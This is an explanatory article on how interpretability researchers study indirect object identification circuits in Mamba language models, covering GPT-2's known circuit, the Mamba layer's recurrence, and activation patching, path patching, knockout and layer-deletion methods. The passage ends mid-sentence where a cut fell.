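# Indirect object identification and other circuits in Mamba language models

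## The IOI task, GPT-2's circuit for it, and the Mamba layer

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a sentence-completion task that researchers use to study how a language model predicts its next word. Given a text such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", the model should continue with "Mary", the only name that has appeared just once. The task comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies the internal components of a trained neural network to try to reconstruct the procedure the network carries out. Researchers in the field describe their findings as circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that suffice for a given behaviour.

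The best-known circuit for IOI is in GPT-2 small, a transformer language model from 2019. Transformers move information between words through components called attention heads, and most research on circuits in language models concerns transformers. Gu and Dao (2023) proposed Mamba, a language model with no attention heads. Mamba is recurrent, meaning that it processes a text one token at a time (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) and carries a memory of fixed size from each token to the next. In Gu and Dao's tests, it predicted text at least as well as transformers of similar size, which makes it worth comparing with GPT-2. Mamba may solve IOI in a similar way or quite differently, and it is an open question how well the methods used to find GPT-2's circuit work on Mamba.

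### The task in two versions

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave the task its standard form. They filled 15 sentence templates with names from a list of 100 English first names and with places and objects from a list of 20 common words, all one token long. Each sentence has two clauses. The first introduces the indirect object (Mary) and the subject (John), in either order. The second names the subject again and ends just before the indirect object.

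Their main metric was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. A logit is the raw score that a model assigns to each candidate for the next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. GPT-2 small averaged a difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which means odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name, and it ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of cases. Researchers still use GPT-2 small and IOI as a test case, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of roughly 80%. That figure is probably lower because of how accuracy was scored, since the right name can score higher than the wrong name but lower than some third word. In Wang and colleagues' data, the right name's average probability was only 49%.

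Most IOI work on Mamba uses a longer version with three names. The example used from here on comes from *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024).

The prompt is "Friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office ...", with the last word of the second sentence left out.

The answer is "Lucas". The prompt has names in five positions. The first mentions are n1 (Isaac), n2 (Lucas) and n3 (Lauren), and the second mentions are n4 (Lauren) and n5 (Isaac). All four templates that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used list three names in the first part and repeat two of them, joined by "and", in the second. The answer can be in any of the first three positions, and the two repeated names can appear in either order, which gives six arrangements.

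Ensign and Garriga-Alonso judged the two-name task too simple and found its results misleading. This could happen because, in prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the most recent name is always wrong and only one other name remains. A model could do well with a crude rule that lowers the score of whichever name came last. In the three-name prompt, that rule eliminates Isaac but doesn't distinguish Lucas from Lauren. To answer reliably, the model has to recognize both repeated names, wherever the unrepeated name appears in the opening list.

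### The circuit in GPT-2 small

At each token position, an attention head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one. These weights are its attention pattern. The head gathers information from those positions in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. Researchers can therefore inspect where a head attends and what it writes. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, swapping in activations from prompts with other names to see which heads affected the ones they had already found. They ended with 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

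| Class of head | Number | Where it acts | What it does in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | attends to the first "John" and writes a signal that the name is a repeat |
| Previous-token | 2 | the token after the first "John" | copies information about "John" from the token before |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | attends to the token after the first "John" and gives the same signal by this other route |
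| S-inhibition | 4 | last token, "to" | attends to the second "John" and turns the name-mover heads away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 3 | last token | attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | last token | attends to the names and lowers their logits |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | last token | copies the answer when the regular name-mover heads are missing |

The circuit finds the names, excludes the one that occurs twice by shifting attention away from it rather than deleting it, and outputs the remaining name. At the second "John", the duplicate-token and induction heads record that the name has occurred before, and where. The S-inhibition heads bring that record to the last token, where it enters the queries of the name-mover heads, which determine where those heads attend. The name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy it.

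Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first mention. When they fed the heads altered prompts that inverted one or both signals, the logit difference was close to 2.31 × (position signal) + 0.99 × (name signal). Here a signal is 1 when intact and −1 when inverted, and the name signal is 0 when it belongs to an unrelated name. GPT-2 small thus relies more on position than on identity to determine which name to avoid.

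The evidence for the name-mover heads is more direct. On average, they gave the indirect object an attention weight of 0.59. To test whether they copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed single names through each head's output weights and checked which tokens ranked highest. The input name was in the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. A reversed version of the test showed that the negative name-mover heads suppress the names they attend to. The researchers speculated that these heads make the model's predictions less confident and so limit the loss when it is wrong. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) follows later work in treating them as a type of copy-suppression head.

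Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident when they disabled all three name-mover heads at once. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads had taken over much of the copying. Four of these behave much like ordinary name-mover heads, two attend equally to both names, and two favour the subject. It is unclear why a trained model would have backup heads, but Wang and colleagues suggest dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training and so encourages redundancy.

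With everything outside it neutralised, the 26-head circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, although a targeted search for omissions exposed gaps in the account. Wang and colleagues also tested the account by using it to predict a failure. If the model works by detecting repeated names, repeating the right answer as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the clauses, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John did not have this effect, which rules out the added length as the cause.

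### One Mamba layer, step by step

A Mamba model is a stack of identical layers. As in GPT-2, each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output back. GPT-2's layers alternate between attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block that transforms each position separately. Gu and Dao merged the two functions into a single block. Danielle Ensign and Gonçalo Paulo (2024) go through this block with code in *Ophiology*, a tutorial on the architecture. The sizes below are for mamba-370m, where Ensign and Garriga-Alonso looked for the IOI circuit.

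1. Input projection. The layer normalises the residual vector of 1,024 numbers and multiplies it by two learned matrices. This produces two vectors of 2,048 numbers each. One continues along the main path, and the other serves later as a gate. Each of the 2,048 entries on the main path is a channel, a one-dimensional stream that runs along the text.
2. Short convolution. Each channel has a filter of four learned weights. The filter replaces the channel's value at a token with a weighted sum of the values at that token and at the three tokens before it, plus a constant. The weights for one relative position, taken across all channels, make up a convolution slice: slice 0 applies to the current token, slice −1 to the previous one, and so on.
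3. SiLU. A simple nonlinear function, z × sigmoid(z), acts on every number separately. It leaves large positive values almost as they were and brings strongly negative ones close to zero. The result, x_t, is the SSM input at token t.
4. State-space model (SSM). This is the recurrent part. It combines x_t with the memory carried over from earlier tokens and produces an output y_t.
5. Gate. The layer multiplies y_t, entry by entry, by the SiLU of the gate vector from step 1. Where the gate is near zero, the channel contributes nothing at this token.
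6. Output projection. A last learned matrix turns the 2,048 numbers back into 1,024, which the layer adds to the residual stream.

Step 4 needs the mathematics. In every channel the memory h_t, or SSM state, consists of 16 numbers. Two equations govern it:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t

In the first equation, A_t is a set of 16 factors, one for each number in the memory, that determine how much of the old memory is kept. B_t determines how strongly the new input enters the memory. In the second equation, C_t determines how the memory contributes to the output, and D passes the current input to the output, bypassing the memory.

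A_t, B_t and C_t all depend on the input; D does not. (One formula in Ensign and Paulo's post gives D a time subscript too, but in their code it is a fixed learned number for each channel.) The dependence of A_t and B_t runs through a step size Δ_t, which the layer computes afresh for every token and channel:

Δ_t = softplus(w · x_t + b), where softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z)

A_t = exp(Δ_t A), B_t = Δ_t W_B x_t, C_t = W_C x_t

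Here x_t is the vector of all 2,048 channels, and w, b, W_B, W_C and A are fixed after training. A is always negative and Δ_t always positive, so the factors in A_t lie between 0 and 1 and the memory cannot grow without bound as the text gets longer. A large Δ_t pushes A_t towards 0, so the channel forgets its past and takes in the current token. When Δ_t is small, A_t stays near 1 and B_t near 0, so the channel keeps its memory and the current token barely changes it. Each channel runs its own recurrence on its own memory, but the channels still affect one another because Δ_t, B_t and C_t are computed from all of them.

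Gu and Dao call this dependence on the input "selection". It distinguishes Mamba from earlier state-space models, in which the corresponding quantities stayed constant along the text. They tested it with a task in which a model has to reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among filler. The Mamba architecture scored 56.4% with a constant recurrence and 99.8% with the selective one. IOI calls for something similar, since the model has to retain a few names through the words about offices and necklaces.

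A small example shows the recurrence at work. Take a single channel whose memory is one number, set A to −1, and replace W_B x_t by the constant 1. Gu and Dao prove that the first equation then reduces to

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t x_t

where g_t is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. So A_t is 1 − g_t and B_t is g_t. Now run the channel over three consecutive tokens of the example prompt, "Lauren went to", starting from an empty memory. The numbers are invented, D is 0.5, and C_t is 0 until the last of the three tokens.

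| Token | x_t | A_t | B_t | h_t | C_t | y_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lauren | 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| went | −1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.52 | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 |
| to | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 1.52 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.468 | 1 | 1.468 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.968 |

At "Lauren" the gate is wide open and the memory stores most of the input. At "went" the gate is nearly shut, so the memory changes little, and because C_t is 0, nothing stored in it reaches the output. At "to" C_t becomes 1 and the stored value reaches the output. Of the 1.468 in memory at that point, 1.458 comes from "Lauren" (1.8 × 0.9 × 0.9), −0.09 from "went" and 0.1 from "to" itself.

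Suppose instead that the gate had stood at 0.9 for "to". The memory would then be 0.1 × 1.52 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.052, a number of similar size, but only 0.162 of it would come from "Lauren". The size of a stored value therefore tells an investigator little about where it came from. (The released code computes B_t by the cheaper formula given earlier, Δ_t times a projection of the input. In this example that would raise the first write factor from 0.9 to about 2.3 and leave the rate of forgetting unchanged.)

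### Why there are no heads to inspect

The arithmetic of the example holds in general. The share of the output at token t that comes from the input at an earlier token s is

C_t × (A_t A_(t−1) … A_(s+1)) × B_s x_s

with the products taken number by number over the 16 entries of the memory and then summed. The factor in front of x_s is a weight that links two positions, so it bears some resemblance to an attention weight. But every channel has its own, and mamba-370m has 2,048 channels in each of 48 layers, or 98,304 in all, where GPT-2 small has 144 heads. The architecture does not bundle the channels into units that each have one attention pattern and one set of output weights. The method that worked so well on GPT-2, finding a head that matters, looking at where it attends and checking what it copies, has no obvious object to start from.

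An investigator of Mamba can ask at which layer, at which token and at which of the six steps a piece of information matters. The layer's design limits where tokens can influence one another, because the projections, the SiLU and the gate treat each position separately. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso point out that information can pass from one token to a later one only in the convolution and the SSM. They call this cross-talk. In a transformer, it occurs only in attention.

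The two channels of cross-talk differ in reach. Within one layer, the convolution reaches back at most three tokens. In the example prompt, "Lucas" is fourteen tokens before the final "to", counting each word and punctuation mark as a token. Convolutions alone could in principle relay the name that far, but only across at least five layers. The SSM can carry it there in a single layer, provided that the gates along the way preserve it.

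Each layer of mamba-370m has an SSM state with a fixed size of 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 numbers, regardless of the text's length. In GPT-2, a name-mover head at the last token attends directly to the position where "Mary" first appeared, because a transformer keeps its record of every earlier position in the context window. A Mamba layer at the last token has only what remains in its state, apart from the few tokens within reach of the convolution. At "Lucas", nothing in the text yet distinguishes that name from "Isaac" or "Lauren", so the model has to carry information about all three names into the second sentence, where the repetitions show which ones to rule out.

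### The two models

Nearly all the evidence comes from two of the Mamba models that Gu and Dao trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. In July 2024, Danielle Ensign, an independent researcher, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso of the research organisation FAR AI published a study of mamba-370m, which has 370 million parameters and 48 layers, numbered 0 to 47. Its Hugging Face page, *mamba-370m* (2023), dates the release to 3 December 2023. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso chose this model because it was the smallest Mamba they found that did the task well, with about 96% accuracy on their three-name templates.

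In October 2024, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University followed with *Towards Universality*, a study of the smaller mamba-130m, which has 130 million parameters, 24 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream. (The lead author is Junxuan Wang; Kevin Wang led the GPT-2 study.) To find out how similar Mamba and transformers are internally, they compared mamba-130m with Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size with the same tokenizer and training text. Their main circuit result concerns induction, the completion of a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. A short appendix covers IOI using two-name sentences, so the evidence for the three-name task comes from mamba-370m alone.

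A Mamba layer is smaller than a transformer layer, so layer numbers in these models are not directly comparable to those in GPT-2. Gu and Dao use two Mamba blocks to match the parameter count of one attention block and one MLP block, which is why mamba-130m has 24 layers and Pythia-160M has 12. By the same measure, the 48 layers of mamba-370m correspond to 24 transformer layers, twice the depth of GPT-2 small.

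## How activations and paths are patched in Mamba

Activation patching is the main method behind the IOI results for Mamba. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. If the copied value changes which name the model predicts, the model was using that value to predict the name. The basic version only requires overwriting internal values, so it works on Mamba as it does on GPT-2, even though Mamba has no attention heads. Some refinements developed for transformers depend on attention and have been harder to transfer.

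### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso run mamba-370m three times for each patch.

1. Clean run. The model processes the original prompt, here the example about Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, and favours "Lucas".
2. Corrupted run. The model processes a copy in which one name differs, so that the right answer differs too. With "Daniel" in place of "Lucas", the answer becomes "Daniel". The program stores the activations from this run.
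3. Patched run. The model processes the clean prompt again, but at one chosen point the program overwrites the activation with the stored value from the corrupted run. The model computes everything downstream from the altered value.

If the output moves towards "Daniel", the chosen activation carried information about the second name. If the output doesn't change, either the activation carried no such information or other components compensated for the patch.

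Patching also works in the opposite direction. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, start from the corrupted prompt, restore one clean activation and measure how much of the original answer returns. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, call this denoising, and call the insertion of corrupted values noising. Noising tests whether a component is necessary, and denoising whether it is sufficient.

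Corrupting activations (noising) and restoring them (denoising) can give different results. If two layers both carry the name and either is enough to produce the answer, corrupting one changes nothing because the other still supplies the name. Restoring one, however, brings the answer back. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso use noising, so they could miss redundant components. This kind of redundancy exists in GPT-2 small, where backup heads made up for most of the damage when researchers disabled the name-mover heads.

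### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Resample ablation replaces an activation with its value from a corrupted prompt. Two older methods need no second prompt. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over many texts.

Zero ablation and mean ablation can both push activations outside their usual range. Suppose a channel is near 2 for some names and near −2 for others, with an average of 0. Both methods would set it to 0, a value that no name produces. The later layers were trained on inputs near 2 and −2, so their response to 0 may have little to do with how the model normally handles names. If performance drops, the researcher can't tell whether the model lost information or received an input it had never learned to handle.

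Zhang and Nanda found this kind of disturbance in GPT-2 small, using random noise instead of zeros or averages. On clean IOI sentences, the name-mover heads gave the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.58. When they replaced the repeated name with the other name, the heads showed the same pattern with the names' roles swapped. When they added noise to the repeated name instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21.

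Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean values of the S-inhibition heads. Recovery of the right answer was complete after the name swap (a score of 1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half after the noise (0.49). The noise had apparently damaged the mechanism itself as well as removing the information. They think the same concern applies to any ablation that gives a model unfamiliar inputs.

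Resample ablation avoids much of this problem because the substitute value comes from an ordinary sentence. It can still create unusual combinations, such as one layer representing "Daniel" while the rest of the network represents "Lucas". It also reveals only what differs between the two prompts. A component that detects that a name should come next will behave almost identically in both runs, so patching it has almost no effect. This works for studying how the model picks one name over another, but the resulting circuit will leave out components that the model uses in the same way for both prompts.

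### Four templates and five corruptions

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso took their templates from the paper that introduced ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits by removing connections one at a time. The templates open in four ways:

- "Then, n1, n2 and n3 went to the [place]."
- "Afterwards n1, n2 and n3 went to the [place]."
- "When n1, n2 and n3 arrived at the [place],"
- "Friends n1, n2 and n3 went to the [place]."

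All four templates continue with "n4 and n5 gave a [object] to". For experiments that patch one token position at a time, the researchers used only the three templates whose names fall at the same positions, so that they could average over prompts.

Each corruption changes one name to keep the comparison simple. This always changes the correct answer, because otherwise a successful patch would not affect the output. In the table, each letter stands for a name, and the dots separate the opening list from the second mentions.

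| Position changed | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | C A B … A B | D A B … A B | C becomes D |
| n2 | A C B … A B | A D B … A B | C becomes D |
| n3 | A B C … A B | A B D … A B | C becomes D |
| n4 | A B C … A C | A B C … B C | B becomes A |
| n5 | A B C … A B | A B C … A C | C becomes B |

A change at n1, n2 or n3 replaces the unrepeated name with a new one. Patching then shows how the identity of the answer gets from the opening list to the output. A change at n4 or n5 alters which names the second part repeats, so patching shows how the model uses the evidence that rules names out. In the example prompt, changing n5 to "Lucas" gives "Lauren and Lucas gave a necklace to", which makes the answer "Isaac". Since each corruption affects different tokens, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso report the results at each position separately for each corruption.

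### The normalized logit difference

To score a patch, let L be the logit of the clean prompt's answer minus the logit of the corrupted prompt's answer. L takes one value in each of the three runs, and the normalized logit difference combines them:

score = (L_patched − L_corrupted) / |L_clean − L_corrupted|

Suppose L is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run. The score is (0.5 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch moved L halfway from its clean value to its corrupted value. A patch with no effect scores 1, and a patch that reproduces the corrupted run scores 0. Scores can fall outside this range. For example, a patched value of 4 would give 1.2. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso plot 1 minus the score in their heatmaps, so that larger numbers mean larger effects.

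They added the absolute value in the denominator themselves. Usually L is higher in the clean run than in the corrupted run, so the absolute value makes no difference. But suppose the model gets both prompts wrong, with L at −1 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run. Without the absolute value, the denominator would be −2. A patched value of 0 would then score 0.5, and a patched value of −3 would score 2, even though −3 means a stronger preference for the wrong name. On such prompts, an automated search for the highest-scoring circuit would favor circuits that more strongly prefer the wrong name.

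With the absolute value, the same two patches score −0.5 and −2, so a higher score always means a stronger preference for the right name. But the unpatched clean run scores −1 instead of 1 on such prompts, so the scale loses its usual meaning there. This should matter little on average, since mamba-370m gets few of the prompts wrong. When the clean and corrupted values of L are equal, the researchers set the denominator to 1 to avoid dividing by zero.

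Ensign and Garriga-Alonso chose this metric on Zhang and Nanda's recommendation. One reason is that if a component raises the logits of all names equally, its effect cancels out in the subtraction, so the component isn't included in the circuit by mistake. Another is that probabilities can hide components that work against the answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03 on corrupted prompts, so restoring such a component could lower the probability by at most 0.03. Using probability, they detected only one of the two negative name-mover heads, while using the logit difference they detected both.

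The metric compares only two names, so it leaves out the third in three-name prompts. When "Daniel" replaces "Lucas", for example, a patch could make the model favour "Lauren" over both without changing the score.

### Where to intervene in a Mamba layer

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso intervene using MambaLens, a software library that gives access to a Mamba model's internal values at named points called hooks. Their experiments use hooks at six main places.

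| Place in the layer | What the program overwrites | What the intervention tests |
|---|---|---|
| Layer input | the residual vector that enters the layer, at one token | whether the layer uses task information at that token |
| Input projection | the vectors about to enter the convolution, at all tokens | whether the task depends on this layer's cross-talk |
| Convolution | the contribution of one convolution slice, at one token | whether a name comes from the current token or from one just before it |
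| SSM input | the vector that enters the recurrence, at one token | whether writing in a different name changes the answer |
| SSM state | the memory h after one token | when a name enters the memory and how long the model needs it there |
| Output projection | the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream | at which token the layer delivers information, or, with zeros, whether the model can do without the layer |

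To patch the input to one layer, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso copy the residual vector and patch only the copy that enters that layer. Patching the residual stream directly would also alter the input to all later layers, because the stream continues past each layer.

The patch at the input projection corrupts the inputs to the convolution at every token. Because the SSM comes after the convolution, it receives only corrupted data, and the layer can no longer move information specific to the clean prompt from one token to another. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso note that cross-talk common to both prompts continues, and that an earlier, unpatched layer may already have brought two names together at one position. The patch also corrupts what each token sends along the main path to its own output, leaving only the gate clean. If the model fails under this patch, it may have needed either that information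 or the cross-talk between tokens.

Patching the SSM state replaces more than patching the SSM input. The state after a given token holds traces of every earlier token, so overwriting it replaces that layer's whole memory of the text so far. Overwriting the SSM input affects one token's contribution. Because Δ_t, B_t and C_t also depend on the SSM input, this patch changes how the layer writes, forgets and reads information as well as the content it stores. In a transformer, by contrast, a researcher can patch an attention head's queries and keys, which determine where it attends, separately from its values, which determine what it copies.

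### Patching one connection

Patching a layer's output affects every later layer that uses it. To find out which later layer matters, researchers patch a single connection, or edge. They can do this because the residual stream is a sum: the input to layer j is the token embedding (the vector that represents the token before the first layer) plus the outputs of all the layers before j. The program can therefore replace one term of the sum:

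patched input_j = input_j − output_i + corrupted output_i

Suppose one entry of layer 20's input is 1.5, and layer 10 contributes 0.4 to it in the clean run and −0.1 in the corrupted run. The patched entry is 1.5 − 0.4 + (−0.1) = 1.0. Only layer 20 receives this value. Layers 15 and 30 still receive layer 10's clean output, although layer 30's input may change indirectly if the patch alters what layer 20 adds to the stream.

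When the program patches several edges in one run, it subtracts the output that layer i produced in that run, which may differ from its clean output because of upstream patches. Subtracting the clean output would leave behind any difference between the two.

Mamba-370m has 1,225 such connections, counting the embedding and the final output as nodes alongside its 48 layers and not distinguishing between token positions. Testing each one separately on many prompts is slow, so Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates all the effects from gradients.

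### Path patching in mamba-130m

Path patching extends the idea from single connections to longer routes through the network. The researcher chooses where a change starts and which routes it may take, and blocks all the others. For their work on mamba-130m, Wang and colleagues at Fudan University used three forward passes:

1. Run the clean prompt and store the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and store the activations.
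3. Run the clean prompt again with the corrupted value inserted at the start of the chosen path. Recompute the activations along the permitted routes, and hold all the others at their clean values.

In path patching, the change in the output measures only the effect that travels along the permitted paths. In ordinary activation patching, every later component responds to the patch, including any that compensate for it. Path patching can keep such components frozen, so it may reveal a contribution that a backup mechanism would otherwise hide. But a large effect in path patching doesn't show that the intact model would fail without that path, because the backup mechanism could compensate.

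In their IOI experiment, Wang and colleagues used two-name sentences such as "Then, Brandon and Mark went to the hospital. Mark gave a computer to", and replaced both names in the corrupted version. They patched the SSM input at each layer and token in turn, and blocked every route through the SSMs of other layers. Because a Mamba layer's main path always runs through its SSM, the change can travel only through the patched layer's memory, then along the residual stream, and perhaps through the gates of later layers. The test therefore shows where a name enters a layer's memory, but only if that same layer carries the name forward.

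For their induction experiments, they used path patching in stages, working backwards. They first patched the SSM state in every layer. After finding a state that mattered, they patched the SSM inputs that feed it at different tokens, and then the convolution inputs that feed the most important of those inputs. They measured the average change in the correct token's logit over 128 random sequences per condition.

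In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) used a related method on Mamba-2.8b, the largest of the original Mamba models. They ran a corrupted prompt and restored the clean residual vector at one layer and token. They then repeated the run with the SSM outputs at that token held at their corrupted values in all layers. If restoring the vector recovers less of the right answer in the second run, the difference must depend on the convolution and the SSM. They did the same for the gates and the layer outputs. Holding a layer's output at its corrupted value also blocks the SSM and gate contributions that feed it, so the three effects overlap and don't add up to a total.

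### Cutting the link between two tokens

Attention knockout, a transformer technique that cuts the flow of information from one token to another, has proved harder to adapt to Mamba. For example, to stop a head from carrying information from "Lucas" to the last token, the researcher sets the attention score for that pair to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero. The last token can still attend to the other tokens.

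Mamba has no attention scores, but its SSM equations determine how much of the output at a later token comes from the SSM input at an earlier one. Sharma and colleagues tried to cut off an earlier token by subtracting its share from the output, but in copying and factual-recall tasks the model could often still use information from that token.

They attribute the failure to the convolution. In Mamba-2.8b, the filter spans four tokens, so information about "Lucas" enters the SSM input at "Lucas" and can also enter at the next three tokens. Removing the contribution at "Lucas" doesn't remove what enters at those later tokens. In principle, the researcher could subtract the name's share there as well, but that share can't be calculated exactly, because the convolution is followed by a SiLU, whose output doesn't divide into one part for each token. For example, if the name contributes 1 to the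 sum inside the convolution and a neighbouring token contributes −1, the SiLU receives 0 and returns 0. Applying the SiLU to each contribution separately would give about 0.73 and −0.27, which add up to 0.46.

Patching a convolution slice avoids this difficulty because it replaces one term before the SiLU and the model recomputes the rest, so the result doesn't have to be divided up afterwards.

Instead of knockout, Sharma and colleagues replaced a token's vector before the convolution with the average vector from 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, in a window of 10 layers. This blocks the token's influence on all later tokens at once, which they acknowledge is less precise than cutting a single link. If the right answer becomes less likely, the blocked information may normally reach the last token directly or through a token in between. The method is also a mean ablation, so it can produce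 unusual activations.

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) write the recurrence as a table of weights, one for each pair of tokens, and treat the table as an implicit attention matrix. To cut the link from one token to another, they set the corresponding entry to zero in every channel of the layer. They then measure the relative change in the right answer's probability.

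The same approach works more directly in Mamba-2, a later version of the architecture whose recurrence can be written as a type of attention. The standard Mamba-2 code never computes the matrix, because a faster method gives the same output, so Endy and colleagues rewrote that part of the model to compute it explicitly.

Endy and colleagues usually cut the link in nine consecutive layers at once, because if they cut it in only one, the information might travel through neighbouring layers and the effect might not show. However, a wide window makes it harder to tell which layer matters, and nine layers are 37.5% of the 24 in mamba-130m. They tested windows of 1 to 15 layers and recommend narrower ones for small models.

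Endy and colleagues argue that this simple version of knockout is good enough because it produces patterns similar to those from transformers. This only partly answers Sharma and colleagues. A clear drop in the right answer's probability is evidence that the link mattered, but the absence of a drop is weak evidence that it didn't, since the convolution may have carried the information past the cut. Endy and colleagues list both the convolution and the gate as outside the method's scope.

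For IOI, this could be a serious gap. If a layer's convolution passes "Lucas" to the next token before the SSM stores it, a cut at "Lucas" will miss the name entirely. Knockout also leaves the name in the SSM state and only removes its contribution to the output at one later token, whereas patching the SSM state changes what the layer stores.

### How the set-up affects the results

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the conclusions of patching studies depend on choices that papers often treat as details. The results depended heavily on which token they corrupted. When they changed the second mention of the subject in GPT-2's IOI task and patched one head at a time, they detected at most one of the three name-mover heads. They found all three with almost every variant of the method when they instead changed the first mentions of both names. How they corrupted the token also mattered. In a test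 of factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, random noise produced peaks two to five times as high as swapping in a different subject did.

The number of layers patched at once also affects the result. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that patching several neighbouring layers together produced peak effects 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects from patching each layer alone. The layers may jointly perform a step that none performs alone, or the joint patch may block other paths that stay open when only one layer is patched. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first and treating any result from patching several layers as a joint effect.

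Makou and colleagues found a similar problem in how researchers evaluate finished circuits. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia transformers. Some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, while stricter ones keep only the connections the search selected. The looser evaluation raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Repeated searches under the same conditions also returned different sets of connections that performed the same function, so a circuit that passes the test may not be the only workable account of the behaviour.

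All of these comparisons come from transformers, and Zhang and Nanda leave other architectures to future work. The size of the patch matters especially in Mamba because patching one layer's SSM state replaces the memory of every channel at once. The result can identify a layer and a token, but not which channels carry the name.

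## Which layers the task depends on

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso ran three experiments to find which of mamba-370m's 48 layers matter for IOI. They corrupted the input to one layer at a time, then deleted layers, and then stopped layers from moving task-relevant information between tokens. Layer 39 appeared important in all three experiments. Layer 0 appeared important in the first two but usually not in the third, and layer 15 appeared important only in the third.

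### Patching one layer at one token

In the first experiment, the researchers patched each layer's input separately at each token position. The prompts are about 20 tokens long, so this took more than 900 patches for each of the five corruptions. They averaged the effect of each patch over 80 prompts. The normalized logit difference changed most when they patched layers 0 and 39.

Layer 0 receives only the token embeddings, so its input differs between the two runs at just one token, the changed name. Patching any other token at this layer replaces a vector with an identical one. By layer 39, the earlier layers may have spread the difference to every token after the changed name.

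The patch at layer 0 changes the layer's input but not the residual stream, so when "Daniel" replaces "Lucas" in that input, all the later layers still receive the clean embedding of "Lucas". The large effect means that they also rely on what layer 0 adds to that embedding.

Because the patch replaces one ordinary name with another, a large effect shows that the layer uses information about that name, but not how it uses that information. A small effect is harder to interpret, because the layer may receive the same information at two tokens when the patch covers only one, or another layer may be able to compensate.

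*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) describes a case of this kind in one of three transformers with about a billion parameters. The paper concludes that the S-inhibition heads and the heads that looked like name-mover heads together form a second route that can produce the answer. Removing the heads that looked like name-mover heads improved IOI performance by 7 percentage points, which on its own would suggest that the model didn't need them. Patching mamba-370m one layer at a time could miss a second route in the same way.

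### Deleting layers

In the second experiment, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso set a layer's output to the residual stream to zero at every token. This experiment had no corrupted prompt, and so no second answer to compare with the right one. Instead, they measured the right name's relative probability among four candidates, the three names in the prompt and the name used for the corruption. The intact model gave the right name 83%, compared with 25% for guessing. This figure measures the strength of the preference for the right name, so it can differ from the model's accuracy, which is about 96%.

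Layers 0 and 39 were again the essential ones. For layer 0, this is weaker evidence about IOI than the patching result, because zeroing a layer removes everything it does, including work unrelated to names. If layer 0 converts every token into a form that later layers require, removing it would damage almost any task.

*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) classifies 76% of the channels in the first layer (layer 0) of mamba-130m as specialists for the marker that begins a text, compared with 0.5% in the median layer. In Mamba-2.8b, the first layer's share is only 10%, so the role of this layer may depend on the size of the model.

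The researchers then deleted layers cumulatively. At each step they removed the layer whose deletion reduced accuracy the least, then retested the rest. They could delete about half of the layers with little loss of accuracy. They found the same robustness in GPT-2 small, so it isn't specific to recurrent models.

It is surprising that a network still works with so many of its layers gone, since each layer was trained on the output of all the layers before it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso consider three explanations:

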